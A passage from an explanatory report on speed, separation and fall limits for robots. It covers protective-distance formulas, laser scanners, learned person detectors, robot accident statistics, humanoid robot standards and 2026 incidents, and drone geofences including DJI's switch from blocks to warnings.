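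protective distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + stopping travel + intrusion distance + position uncertainties

Human travel is how far the person can walk towards the robot before it stops. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s. The next two terms are the two parts of the stopping-distance formula. The intrusion distance is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. The uncertainties are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

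The example below is for a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then needs 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Stopping travel | from the robot's braking data | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance | from the sensor's data | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties | person and robot together | 0.10 m |
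| Protective distance | | 1.19 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.20 m in the same 0.4 s, which would increase the required protective distance to 1.75 m. Halving the robot's speed, with the same braking, shortens the distance to 0.79 m, mainly because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk.

The intrusion distance depends on the sensor. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the usual rule for light-beam sensors as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. If d is 40 mm, the intrusion distance is 208 mm, about the value in the example.

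The person's position is usually much less certain than the robot's. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a laser scanner to measure the gap between them and attributes the error in the person's position to coarse scanner resolution, imperfect alignment of the scans and the rounding of measured points into small cubes. It puts the robot's error at about 0.1 mm, which is negligible. Bricher and Müller had to allow for a larger robot error because their geometric model of the arm was off by 7 to 11 mm.

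Small changes in the assumptions can make the required separation distance look much shorter than it is. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, calculates 0.236 m for a Universal Robots UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation assumes that the robot reacts in 4 milliseconds and then stops in 0.1 s over 0.05 m. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m. Correcting this raises the distance to 0.44 m, which still excludes the sensor's delay.

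### From distance to permitted speed

A limiter needs the rule the other way round, as the highest speed permitted at the distance it has just measured. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this form. Solving the protective-distance formula for speed gives

speed = √(walking speed² + (braking × reaction time)² + 2 × braking × (distance − margin)) − braking × reaction time − walking speed

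where the margin is the intrusion distance plus the uncertainties. If the walking speed is zero, this becomes the formula for stopping before a fixed boundary. With the figures from the example, the robot may travel at 1.81 m/s when the person is 2 m away, at 1.0 m/s at 1.19 m and at 0.5 m/s at 0.79 m. It must stand still at 0.46 m.

Many installations use a simpler method. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stops. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around a fixed arm. The permitted speed rises in a straight line from zero at the edge of the protective field to full speed at the edge of the warning field. The line is safe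 if both ends satisfy the formula, because the formula's curve lies above the line between them. Halfway between 0.46 m and 1.19 m, for example, the line gives a limit of 0.50 m/s and the formula gives 0.55 m/s.

### Laser scanners on mobile robots

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane and times the reflections. An engineer stores the outline of a protective field in the scanner, which triggers a stop when anything inside the outline reflects the beam. The scanner does not need to identify the object and does not depend on the learned controller.

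On a mobile robot, the field moves with the machine, and the length it needs depends on speed. The table uses a reaction time of 0.2 s, a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² and the 0.30 m margin from the previous example.

| Robot speed | Field needed if the person stands still | Field needed if the person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.46 m | 1.18 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.87 m |
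| 2.0 m/s | 1.70 m | 3.62 m |

A robot needs a long protective field to travel fast and a short one to drive up to a shelf, so engineers store several fields and a safety controller switches between them according to measured wheel speed. The longer field has to be active before the robot accelerates and stay active until the wheels have actually slowed.

The limit also depends on the wheel sensor. If the sensor reads 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the scanner switches to the 0.75 m field meant for a stationary person. The robot then travels 0.4 m before the brakes engage, and it is still moving at 1.6 m/s when it hits a person standing at the edge of the field.

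The scanner also misses objects above or below its flat scanning plane. A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the legs of a table but not the table top, a raised fork or a load that sticks out from a shelf. It also misses the fingers of somebody picking up a dropped part if they are below the plane. Polished metal can deflect the beam so that no reflection returns, or so that the reflection takes a longer route and the object seems farther away. Clear glass lets most of the beam through.

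A scanner near the floor detects people's legs, but a person leaning forward can stretch a hand well over half a metre ahead of their legs, so an intrusion distance of 0.20 m would be too small. Engineers have to allow for this reach, and Bricher and Müller name the large allowance as the reason scanner-based cells are slow. Additional sensors can cover the space above the scanner's plane, but depth cameras produce images that software has to interpret, and that software is increasingly a learned model.

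### Amazon's proposed supervisor

The warehouse robot in Negri's proposal from Amazon Robotics works this way. It carries shelves and goods among people at up to 2 m/s. A neural network with 180 million parameters combines data from a 360-degree laser scanner and a forward-facing depth camera. The proposal's comparisons use an assumed baseline design with no way to detect when this network has become unreliable, so they do not describe the robots Amazon runs today.

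Negri analyses the design with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Instead of listing parts that might break, the analyst goes through each command in the system and asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or to keep it up for too long. This yields nine unsafe control actions:

| Command or output | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| Stop | Missing, with a person within braking distance |
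| Stop | Too late, because an overloaded fleet delays the AI by 150 ms |
| Stop | Kept up with nobody there, after the AI misclassifies an object |
| Resume | Given while a person is still close |
| Slow down | Missing, with a person within 2 m |
| Slow down | Too weak, to 1.5 m/s where the limit is 1.0 m/s |
| Reroute | Missing, because an old map does not show a restricted zone |
| Update of the robot's surroundings | Based on a position that is more than 0.2 m off |
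| Update of the robot's surroundings | Wrong but confident, because the input is unlike the training data |

In most of the causal scenarios, no part breaks. In one, another robot drives past and blocks the scanner for 67 milliseconds just as a person steps into the blind spot. In that time, the robot and the person can get about 0.24 m closer. In another, people wear yellow vests that were not in the training data. In a third, the warehouse lighting changes colour and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months, which would more than quadruple its errors without setting off an alarm. Negri presents these scenarios as results of the analysis, not as recorded incidents.

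The proposed supervisor sits between the human operator and the navigation software. It has three parts:

- A monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors.
- A decision engine responds in steps, from a change of operating mode through a lower speed to an emergency stop.
- A state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate risks a little way ahead.

The proposed design also requires the receiver to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the sender repeats the command up to three times. This is meant to address a scenario in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop command and neither the sender nor the receiver detects the loss.

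These measures deal well with slow deterioration. When the monitor detects drift or unfamiliar input, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. That is reasonable for a change in lighting, but a robot travelling at 2 m/s could cover almost 4 m in that time, so the measure does little to protect a person the network has just missed. The supervisor isn't meant to improve detection itself. Negri assigns the target of 98 per cent coverage to the existing perception software, to be reached "through extensive training". Oddly, the target is higher, at 99 per cent, for a robot that has lost one of its sensors.

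According to one slide, the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements. This appears to mean that each requirement has a part of the design assigned to it, because the tests have not taken place. In March 2026 the analysis, design and simulations were still under way, and Amazon Robotics had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120.

### When the person detector is a learned model

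Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing sensors can hardly distinguish a person from a machine, so a robot arm slows down for every automated cart that passes. They propose a detector that recognises people, which would allow a shorter protective distance for carts, since a collision with a cart costs only money. A pressure-sensitive floor cannot always tell the two apart by weight, because a worker's foot presses on it with an estimated 25 to 60 kg and a cart's wheel with an estimated 50 to 200 kg. They chose thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away. But clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal, so the system is most likely to mistake a worker for a cart when the worker is well covered.

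Bricher and Müller tested four learned methods with a depth camera at the University of Linz. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. When the person came close, the system slowed the arm to speeds at which contact would be safe. The best method shortened the work cycle by more than 15 per cent compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35 per cent compared with an arm that always ran slowly.

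A safety engineer would also have to allow for the system's errors and delays. Depth errors stayed within about 10 to 15 cm when the person was less than 4 m from the camera, but could exceed half a metre beyond 5 m. Delays added as much as 1.4 m to the protective distance, or almost 0.9 s of walking. Bricher and Müller took the longest delay they observed in five minutes as the maximum, although the safety standards call for the worst case. Their software also discards depth readings close to zero as camera errors, so it could miss a hand held right in front of the lens.

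More seriously, one method did not detect the person at all in some poses. The experiments used one test subject and one task, and the researchers state that the system is neither certified nor ready for use.

They suggest using the share of failed detections to estimate the reliability figures that ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 require. But those figures cover only random failures, and a network that misses a crouching person will probably miss the next one too. A second computer running the same network would miss both, and the self-tests that catch a dead sensor would not detect the problem.

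If a robot meets a person in its path once an hour and its network misses 2 per cent of them, it fails dangerously 0.02 times an hour. That is 20,000 times the maximum rate that performance level d permits, 10⁻⁶ an hour. The comparison is rough, because the camera takes many pictures of each person and the network may detect the person in a later one. Later pictures do not help if the network missed the person because of a vest or a posture that stays the same. To show by testing that the network misses no more than one person in a million, engineers would need about three million encounters without a miss, sixty times the number of scenarios in Amazon's target.

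Standards bodies have not settled how to close this gap. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report recognises AI inside a safety function as one possible arrangement, which includes a learned person detector that triggers the stop. The report sets no requirements, but a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, could. Negri's slides listed it in March 2026 as expected that year. Existing standards require validated worst-case response times and protection against failures with a shared cause, and these requirements apply to a learned detector as they do to any other sensor.

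Companies are nevertheless getting new person-detecting systems certified. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces a fenceless arm with a top speed of 10 m/s and built-in detection of nearby objects. The testing company SGS Fimko certified its safety functions to level d. The announcement uses the label "Physical AI" but describes the sensing as range-based, which need not involve a learned model. The certificate covers only the arm, so the installer must still validate the protective distance.

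Until standards settle the question, the safest way to use a learned detector is probably to let it slow the robot but never shorten the scanner's protective field. The scanner then still protects anyone the detector misses. The projects at Linz and Offenburg (where Himmelsbach's group works) instead use recognition to permit higher speeds or shorter distances. This produces the gain in productivity, but it also makes a missed detection dangerous.

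### How robot accidents happen

Separation monitoring is designed for a person who walks up to a working robot. Accident records suggest that many serious accidents happen in other ways. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in the national register of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 34 and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power struck the victim.

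At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The register describes the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, but Layne cautions that the later descriptions are also more detailed.

The total is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a figure from the same federal research institute, NIOSH. The difference may be due to different definitions of a robot, since the register has no separate code for robots. Layne believes his keyword search missed some cases.

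In 1984 NIOSH investigated the death of a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. Another worker climbed on top of a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine started its next cycle automatically. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. In each case the machine still had power. The standard precaution is lockout, in which the worker switches off the energy supply and padlocks the switch. Lockout protects the worker whatever software controls the robot.

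Korean accident records show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent happened during maintenance, 11 per cent during installation or preparation, and 46 per cent during operation. Most of the accidents during operation happened in abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Trapping or crushing injured 191 people, and collisions injured 134.

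Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, including entering dangerous places. That label can obscure the role of design. A worker may reach into a running cell because a proper stop and restart takes several minutes, and the designers could have made the restart quicker or the cell harder to enter.

Less severe injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 937 involved fixed robots and 64 mobile ones. About 85 per cent required only medical treatment or no more than a week off work. Strain and overexertion, for instance from loading parts, caused about a fifth of the claims, and limits on the robot would not have prevented most of these.

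Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed, which is plausible, but the study has no figures for how many robots were in use or how long people worked near them. They also class three quarters of the claims as collaborative, but this refers to the kind of task, such as assembly or welding, and does not show that arms sold as collaborative caused most of the injuries.

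In one of the Ohio cases, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over his hand. A scanner that monitors the floor ahead of a vehicle would not detect a hand underneath it. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the American regulator OSHA, calls for guards and collision avoidance that detect individual limbs, and especially for measures to prevent finger amputations. Suresh and colleagues put the number of severe incidents in those reports at 77 for 2015 to 2022.

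Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to involve traditional industrial robots, so they are evidence about safeguards and not about learned controllers. They still bear on how engineers should set limits for those controllers, because workers have more reason to enter the danger zone if a robot jams on unfamiliar objects or its limiter often intervenes unnecessarily. After a jam or a limiter stop, the robot should stay still until someone outside the zone has checked that the zone is empty and restarted the robot by hand.

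## Humanoid robots, for which stopping can be dangerous

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, whereas an arm bolted to the floor or a cart on four wheels can stay still without power. If a limiter cuts the power, the usual way to make a factory machine safe, the two-legged robot falls over. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid could then crush someone. Some models now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg). According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the full year.

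### The energy of a fall

A moving robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × mass × speed². A fall releases mass × 9.81 × the distance in metres that the centre of mass drops. The table compares the two energies for an 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. The last row is for Bolt, a 75 kg running robot whose developers claim a top speed of 10 m/s, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026).

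| Motion | Energy |
|---|---|
| Walking at 0.5 m/s | 10 J |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 40 J |
| Falling to the floor | 706 J |
| Bolt running at 10 m/s | 3,750 J |

The fall releases about 70 times as much energy as the slow walk. The true figure is slightly lower, because the robot's centre of mass is still above the floor when it lies flat. The robot would have to move at 4.2 m/s for its motion to carry as much energy as its fall. A speed limit therefore limits the energy of the smaller hazard, unless the robot is running faster than that.

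A falling robot may hit only the floor, so its energy alone doesn't determine the injury. We can estimate the force on a person by treating the robot as a stiff, uniform rod 1.8 m tall that tips over its feet. If an adult is standing 1.2 m away, the top of the rod hits them in the chest at 3.8 m/s, with an effective mass of 27 kg. The two-mass formula for robot arms then gives a peak force of about 2,400 N, nearly nine times the 280 N that the contact limits permit. The same formula gives about 410 N for the robot walking into a free chest at 0.5 m/s, if its whole mass takes part, which is still almost half again the limit. These figures are rough, because the body does not behave like a simple spring at forces so far above the pain threshold.

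Starting from a tilt of 5 degrees, the rod takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor and can hit anyone within 1.8 m. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.0 m. Separation monitoring would therefore need a distance of about 3.8 m before any allowance for sensor errors, compared with 1.19 m for the arm in the earlier example. Pressing an emergency stop button on the robot's body is risky, because the robot could fall on anyone close enough to reach it.

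Falling also changes which failures count as dangerous. A needless power cut to a walking humanoid is a dangerous failure, unlike a needless stop of a cart. So are failures of the battery, motors or balance software that make the robot fall. If a robot falls once in 1,000 hours and somebody is within reach a tenth of the time, it falls near a person 10⁻⁴ times an hour. That is a hundred times the maximum rate of dangerous failures for performance level d, the level ISO 10218 normally requires for large arms.

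### The draft ISO 25785-1

Until recently, no safety standard covered these machines in factories. According to the proposal for a new one, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry.

*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), which has reached the committee-draft stage, is meant to close this gap. It applies to any ground robot that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels, with any number of arms. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the industry could hardly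 agree on what a humanoid is. The committee chose loss of balance as the criterion instead.

Working group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is writing the text. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries take part. Franklin expects publication around May 2028 and calls 36 months fast for a standard. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, is planned to follow separately.

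The scope leaves out much of what humanoids do today. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, not shows, restaurants or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, which probably rules out many remote-controlled demonstrations, even inside a factory.

### China's 0.5 m/s

China has moved faster: its market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoids on 15 October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers simulated testing, according to state broadcaster 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). 东方财富网's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布 越疆参与起草两项标准* (2026) lists the motion control standard as GB/T 48317.4-2026.

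The 0.5 m/s figure comes from *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview with E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the motion-control part. The article calls 0.5 m/s the "recommended maximum speed" for a robot approaching people, but also a "safety red line" in the national standard.

Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the first is probably more accurate. GB/T marks a voluntary standard, although according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026), a technology news report, such a standard becomes binding in effect once an administrative rule cites it. The speed figure may also be only advice within the standard. Chinese standards distinguish between "shall" and "should", and the newspaper uses both terms for other values. The robot shall recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, while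 the control cycle of each joint should take no more than 1 millisecond. The word "recommended" suggests that the speed is a "should" value, although the newspaper does not quote the clause.

Most of the other figures are minimum requirements for performance. The robot must update its information about its own posture at least 200 times a second because, according to E, it can barely move at lower rates. It must also be able to walk steadily at 1 m/s or more on a flat floor without a load. E describes the figures as minimums, but a speed limit near people is a maximum, and it only works if something reliably enforces it.

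As with the rover in Pisa, a limiter would have to do more than cap the commanded speed. *Locomotion Control*, the manual for one of AgiBot's humanoids, warns developers that the robot's real speed deviates from the speed they command, so the limiter would have to measure the real speed. It would also have to detect people.

A strict limit might even cause falls. In a simple model of walking, with all the mass on top of a weightless leg, a robot that wants to come to rest has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by

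step distance = speed × √(height of centre of mass / 9.81)

At 0.5 m/s that distance is 0.15 m, and at 1 m/s it is 0.30 m. Slower walking leaves more room for recovery, which is a benefit of the Chinese figure. But if someone bumps into the robot and pushes it to 1 m/s, it has to take a quick, long step to stay upright. A limiter that held it to 0.5 m/s at that moment would prevent that step. The limit should therefore apply to planned travel but not to recovery steps.

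On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua). Most coverage concerned the ethics standard, which would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. The ministry allowed a week for comments and 18 months to develop each standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If work starts promptly, the mechanical standard could be ready in mid-2028, about when ISO expects to publish its own.

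### What makers do in the meantime

The most dependable measure is a barrier. Mint reports that humanoids from the American company Agility already work in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage. A strong enough cage protects people outside it from a fall, whatever the cause, but it also keeps people and robots from working side by side, which is much of the reason for building a robot in human form. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028, shortly before the ISO standard is due.

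The German company Neura Robotics relies on controlled collapse for its two-legged robot 4NE1, which weighs 80 kg. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

This is a sensible idea, because a robot that folds up reaches less far than one that topples at full length. If the leg motors still work, they can also absorb up to 470 of the 706 joules by slowing the descent from 0.9 to 0.3 m. A limp knee will at least fold, but a jammed one may tip the robot sideways. Reger's account is a maker's claim without test results. A convincing test would drop the robot many times, with different joints disabled, and measure how far it reaches and how hard it hits. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi,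 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, including falls and hardware failures, and that safety standards lag behind the technology.

Other makers have given up legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts long arms on a wheeled base and keeps the battery and electronics low down. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". That is plausible when it stands still, and cutting the power is then an acceptable safe state again. While it is moving, the claim depends on posture. A wheeled robot starts to tip forward when its braking exceeds

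tipping deceleration = 9.81 × distance from centre of mass to front wheels / height of centre of mass

where the distance is measured along the floor. With a centre of mass 0.5 m high and 0.3 m behind the front wheels, the robot tolerates 5.9 m/s². If it stretches its arms forward with a heavy load, the centre of mass might rise to 0.8 m and move to within 0.1 m of the wheels. It would then tip at 1.2 m/s², which is less than ordinary braking in a warehouse. A limiter can prevent this by restricting reach, load and speed together, and such a limit is much easier to verify than balance on two legs.

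Nvidia offers a separate safety computer. Its Halos system for robots combines the robot's own computer with external sensors and monitoring software. If one system misreads a situation, another should be able to override it, according to Business Report's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Journal that the system stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working. These are the company's descriptions, not test results.

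Goel also said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and share more context. A safety computer with information about the robot's next actions can avoid unnecessary stops, but any sensor, model or chip that the two systems share could cause both to fail. The problem is worse for a humanoid. A separate computer can stop an arm on its own by cutting the arm's power, but a walking humanoid has to be kept upright as it stops, usually by the same control software that the safety computer is there to monitor.

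### The incidents of 2026

In early June 2026 a video spread of a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicking a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and, citing the Shanghai Daily, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about the staff's slow reaction. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών* places the show in Urumqi's botanical garden and reports that the robot stumbled backwards after the kick, regained its balance and kept performing.

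Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If they were right, no limit failed, and the robot carried out a kick from its routine with nothing to prevent it from doing so when a child was in range. The press accounts describe no active speed, force or distance limit and do not specify whether a person triggered the kick. The robot continued after the kick, which suggests at least that contact with a person did not end the routine.

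A limit of 0.5 m/s on walking speed would probably not have helped, because a robot can kick while its body hardly moves. For example, 3 kg of leg moving at 5 m/s carries 38 J, almost four times the energy of an 80 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s. Humanoids therefore need separate limits for their limbs, and a show robot needs clear space around it that extends at least as far as it can reach.

NDTV also describes an accident a month earlier at a school sports day in Xinjiang, where a robot tripped and fell seconds into its performance, then kicked out at the performers around it. NDTV attributes the fall to confusion over the number of people present, but cites no investigation. Cutting the power would have been the right response once the robot was on the ground, because it couldn't fall any further.

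Even less is known about the restaurant incident. Mint mentions a humanoid "dancing uncontrollably" there, but does not describe the cause, the robot's limits or how the episode ended. Makers told the Journal they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. That is mildly reassuring at most, because many of the robots still work behind barriers or perform at a distance from the audience.

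### What the limiter should command

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for plant engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. The article therefore recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance, then test the machine by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and checking whether it behaves as planned.

The best exit for a humanoid depends on whether it still has its balance. The table lists the exits in order of preference, based on the energies above.

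| State of the robot | Command | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, touching nobody | Stand still, then sit or kneel and switch off | Balance control and leg motors |
| Balanced, but pressing on a person | Release and withdraw the limb while balancing | The same, and the limb's motors |
| Falling | Fold up, away from people if possible | Leg motors and, to choose a direction, person detection |
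| On the ground | Cut the power | Only the power switch |

A rough calculation shows why cutting the power should be the last resort. If a faulty controller swings a 3 kg arm at 2 m/s, the blow carries 6 J, while a fall releases 706 J. If harm were proportional to energy, cutting the power would do more expected harm than allowing one certain blow whenever the chance of the robot falling on someone exceeded about 1 per cent. Harm isn't strictly proportional to energy, and an arm can strike many times or trap someone's neck, so an operator should sometimes cut the power regardless. But in most other cases, a button that always cuts the power gives the wrong response.

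Freezing the joints doesn't always work either. A robot with locked joints stays upright only if its centre of mass is above its feet, and in mid-stride it often isn't. Designers could require the robot to use a gait near people that always keeps its centre of mass above a foot. The robot could then freeze safely at almost any moment, but it would walk very slowly.

The more ambitious option is a Simplex arrangement with a second, conventional balance controller that only stands, steps and sits down. To be independent, it would need its own computer and sensors for tilt and joint position, but it would still share the motors and probably the battery. Under Sha's rule, the monitor would have to exclude any state in which a child is standing where the robot would need to put its foot.

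Such a monitor would mostly act before a dilemma arose. It would prevent the robot from starting a kick, which leaves it on one leg, while anyone was within striking or falling distance, and it would slow the robot's walk when there was little free floor ahead. It could do nothing if the battery failed mid-step. The only protection then is a low, light robot, a method of collapsing that works without power, or enough separation from people. For a robot 1.8 m tall, that separation means a distance of about 3.8 m or a barrier.

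## Geofences on drones

Like a humanoid robot, a drone with rotors stays up only while its motors work. A geofence's designer therefore has to decide where the boundary runs, what the drone should do there, and how far ahead of it the drone should start.

Drone geofences come in three designs. The first warns the pilot, who decides what to do. The second is built into the autopilot and stops it from flying the drone across the boundary. The third is an independent device with its own computer and position data, which can end the flight even if the autopilot fails. Only the third limits the drone from outside the software that flies it. Most experience so far comes from human pilots and conventional autopilots, but an independent device works the same way when a learned controller issues the commands.

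### Position, polygon and buffer

A drone's satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals from at least four satellites. The result is usually right to within a few metres under open sky. The fence is a polygon, stored as a list of corner coordinates, often with a height limit. It can enclose the permitted area (stay-in) or a prohibited one, such as an airport or a prison (stay-out).

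The software then has to work out whether the drone is inside the fence. In ray casting, it draws a straight line from the drone to a distant point and counts how many edges of the polygon the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The winding-number method follows the polygon's boundary all the way round and counts how many times it circles the drone. Any number other than zero means the drone is inside. A carelessly written program can give the wrong answer in some cases, such as when the line in ray casting passes exactly through a corner.

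The fence also needs a buffer. A drone that brakes to a hover needs the usual stopping distance. A drone that loses power keeps its forward speed as it falls, and without wind or air resistance it covers

ground distance = speed × (reaction time + √(2 × height / 9.81))

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and, for hovering, a braking deceleration of 3 m/s².

| Speed | Brake to a hover | Cut power at 30 m | Cut power at 120 m |
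|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7 m | 15 m | 27 m |
| 8 m/s | 15 m | 24 m | 44 m |
| 20 m/s | 77 m | 59 m | 109 m |

A drone's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, while the horizontal distance it travels as it falls grows only in proportion to speed. A slow drone therefore needs less room to brake than to fall, but a fast drone at low height needs more. The fast drone may be too close to the geofence to brake in time, even though cutting its power would still bring it down inside.

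Hovering is the gentlest response, but it only postpones the problem until the battery runs down. Landing ends the flight but needs working motors and a working flight controller. Cutting the power needs only a switch, but it drops the drone on whatever is below. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, notes that a blunt 5 kg object falling about 3 m could kill a person. Cutting the power is therefore safe only over ground that has been kept clear.

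### DJI's fence and its withdrawal

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, introduced no-fly zones around airports in 2013. It added more after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that a drone would not take off inside a zone, and that one approaching the edge slowed down automatically and hovered.

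*Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes an update that added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires. The update also let pilots with a verified account unlock some zones themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card. An airline might do this to inspect its own aircraft with a drone. A fence that pilots can unlock mainly protects against mistakes and does little to stop somebody determined to cross it.

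DJI's geofence was a block built into the drone's own control system. Young, Dill and colleagues point out in *SAFEGUARD* that geofences in commercial drones typically share a processor and an operating system with the autopilot, and most rely on satellite navigation alone. A software crash or an incorrect position reading can therefore make the autopilot and the fence fail together.

DJI began to replace the block with warnings in January 2024, in the United Kingdom, Belgium, France, Germany and some other European countries. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the rest of the EU was due in January 2025. DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025. The app there now shows zones from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a pilot who flies towards one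 gets an alert and can ignore it.

DJI argued that operators should have control of their flights because regulators hold them responsible. It also argued that the authorities can now enforce the rules themselves using Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Few formal rules for drones existed when DJI built its geofences. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* notes that the American change came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones, which led some people to suspect retaliation. DJI denied this, and its denial is supported by the fact that it had started making the change in Europe a year earlier.

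Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI's argument about Remote ID does not address this problem, because Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a violation but does not stop someone who doesn't know the airport is there and dismisses the alert.

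The gap is widest for drones under 250 g, which have lost DJI's geofence and may also lack Remote ID, its supposed replacement. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that the geofence used to cover these models and that their pilots can switch Remote ID off.

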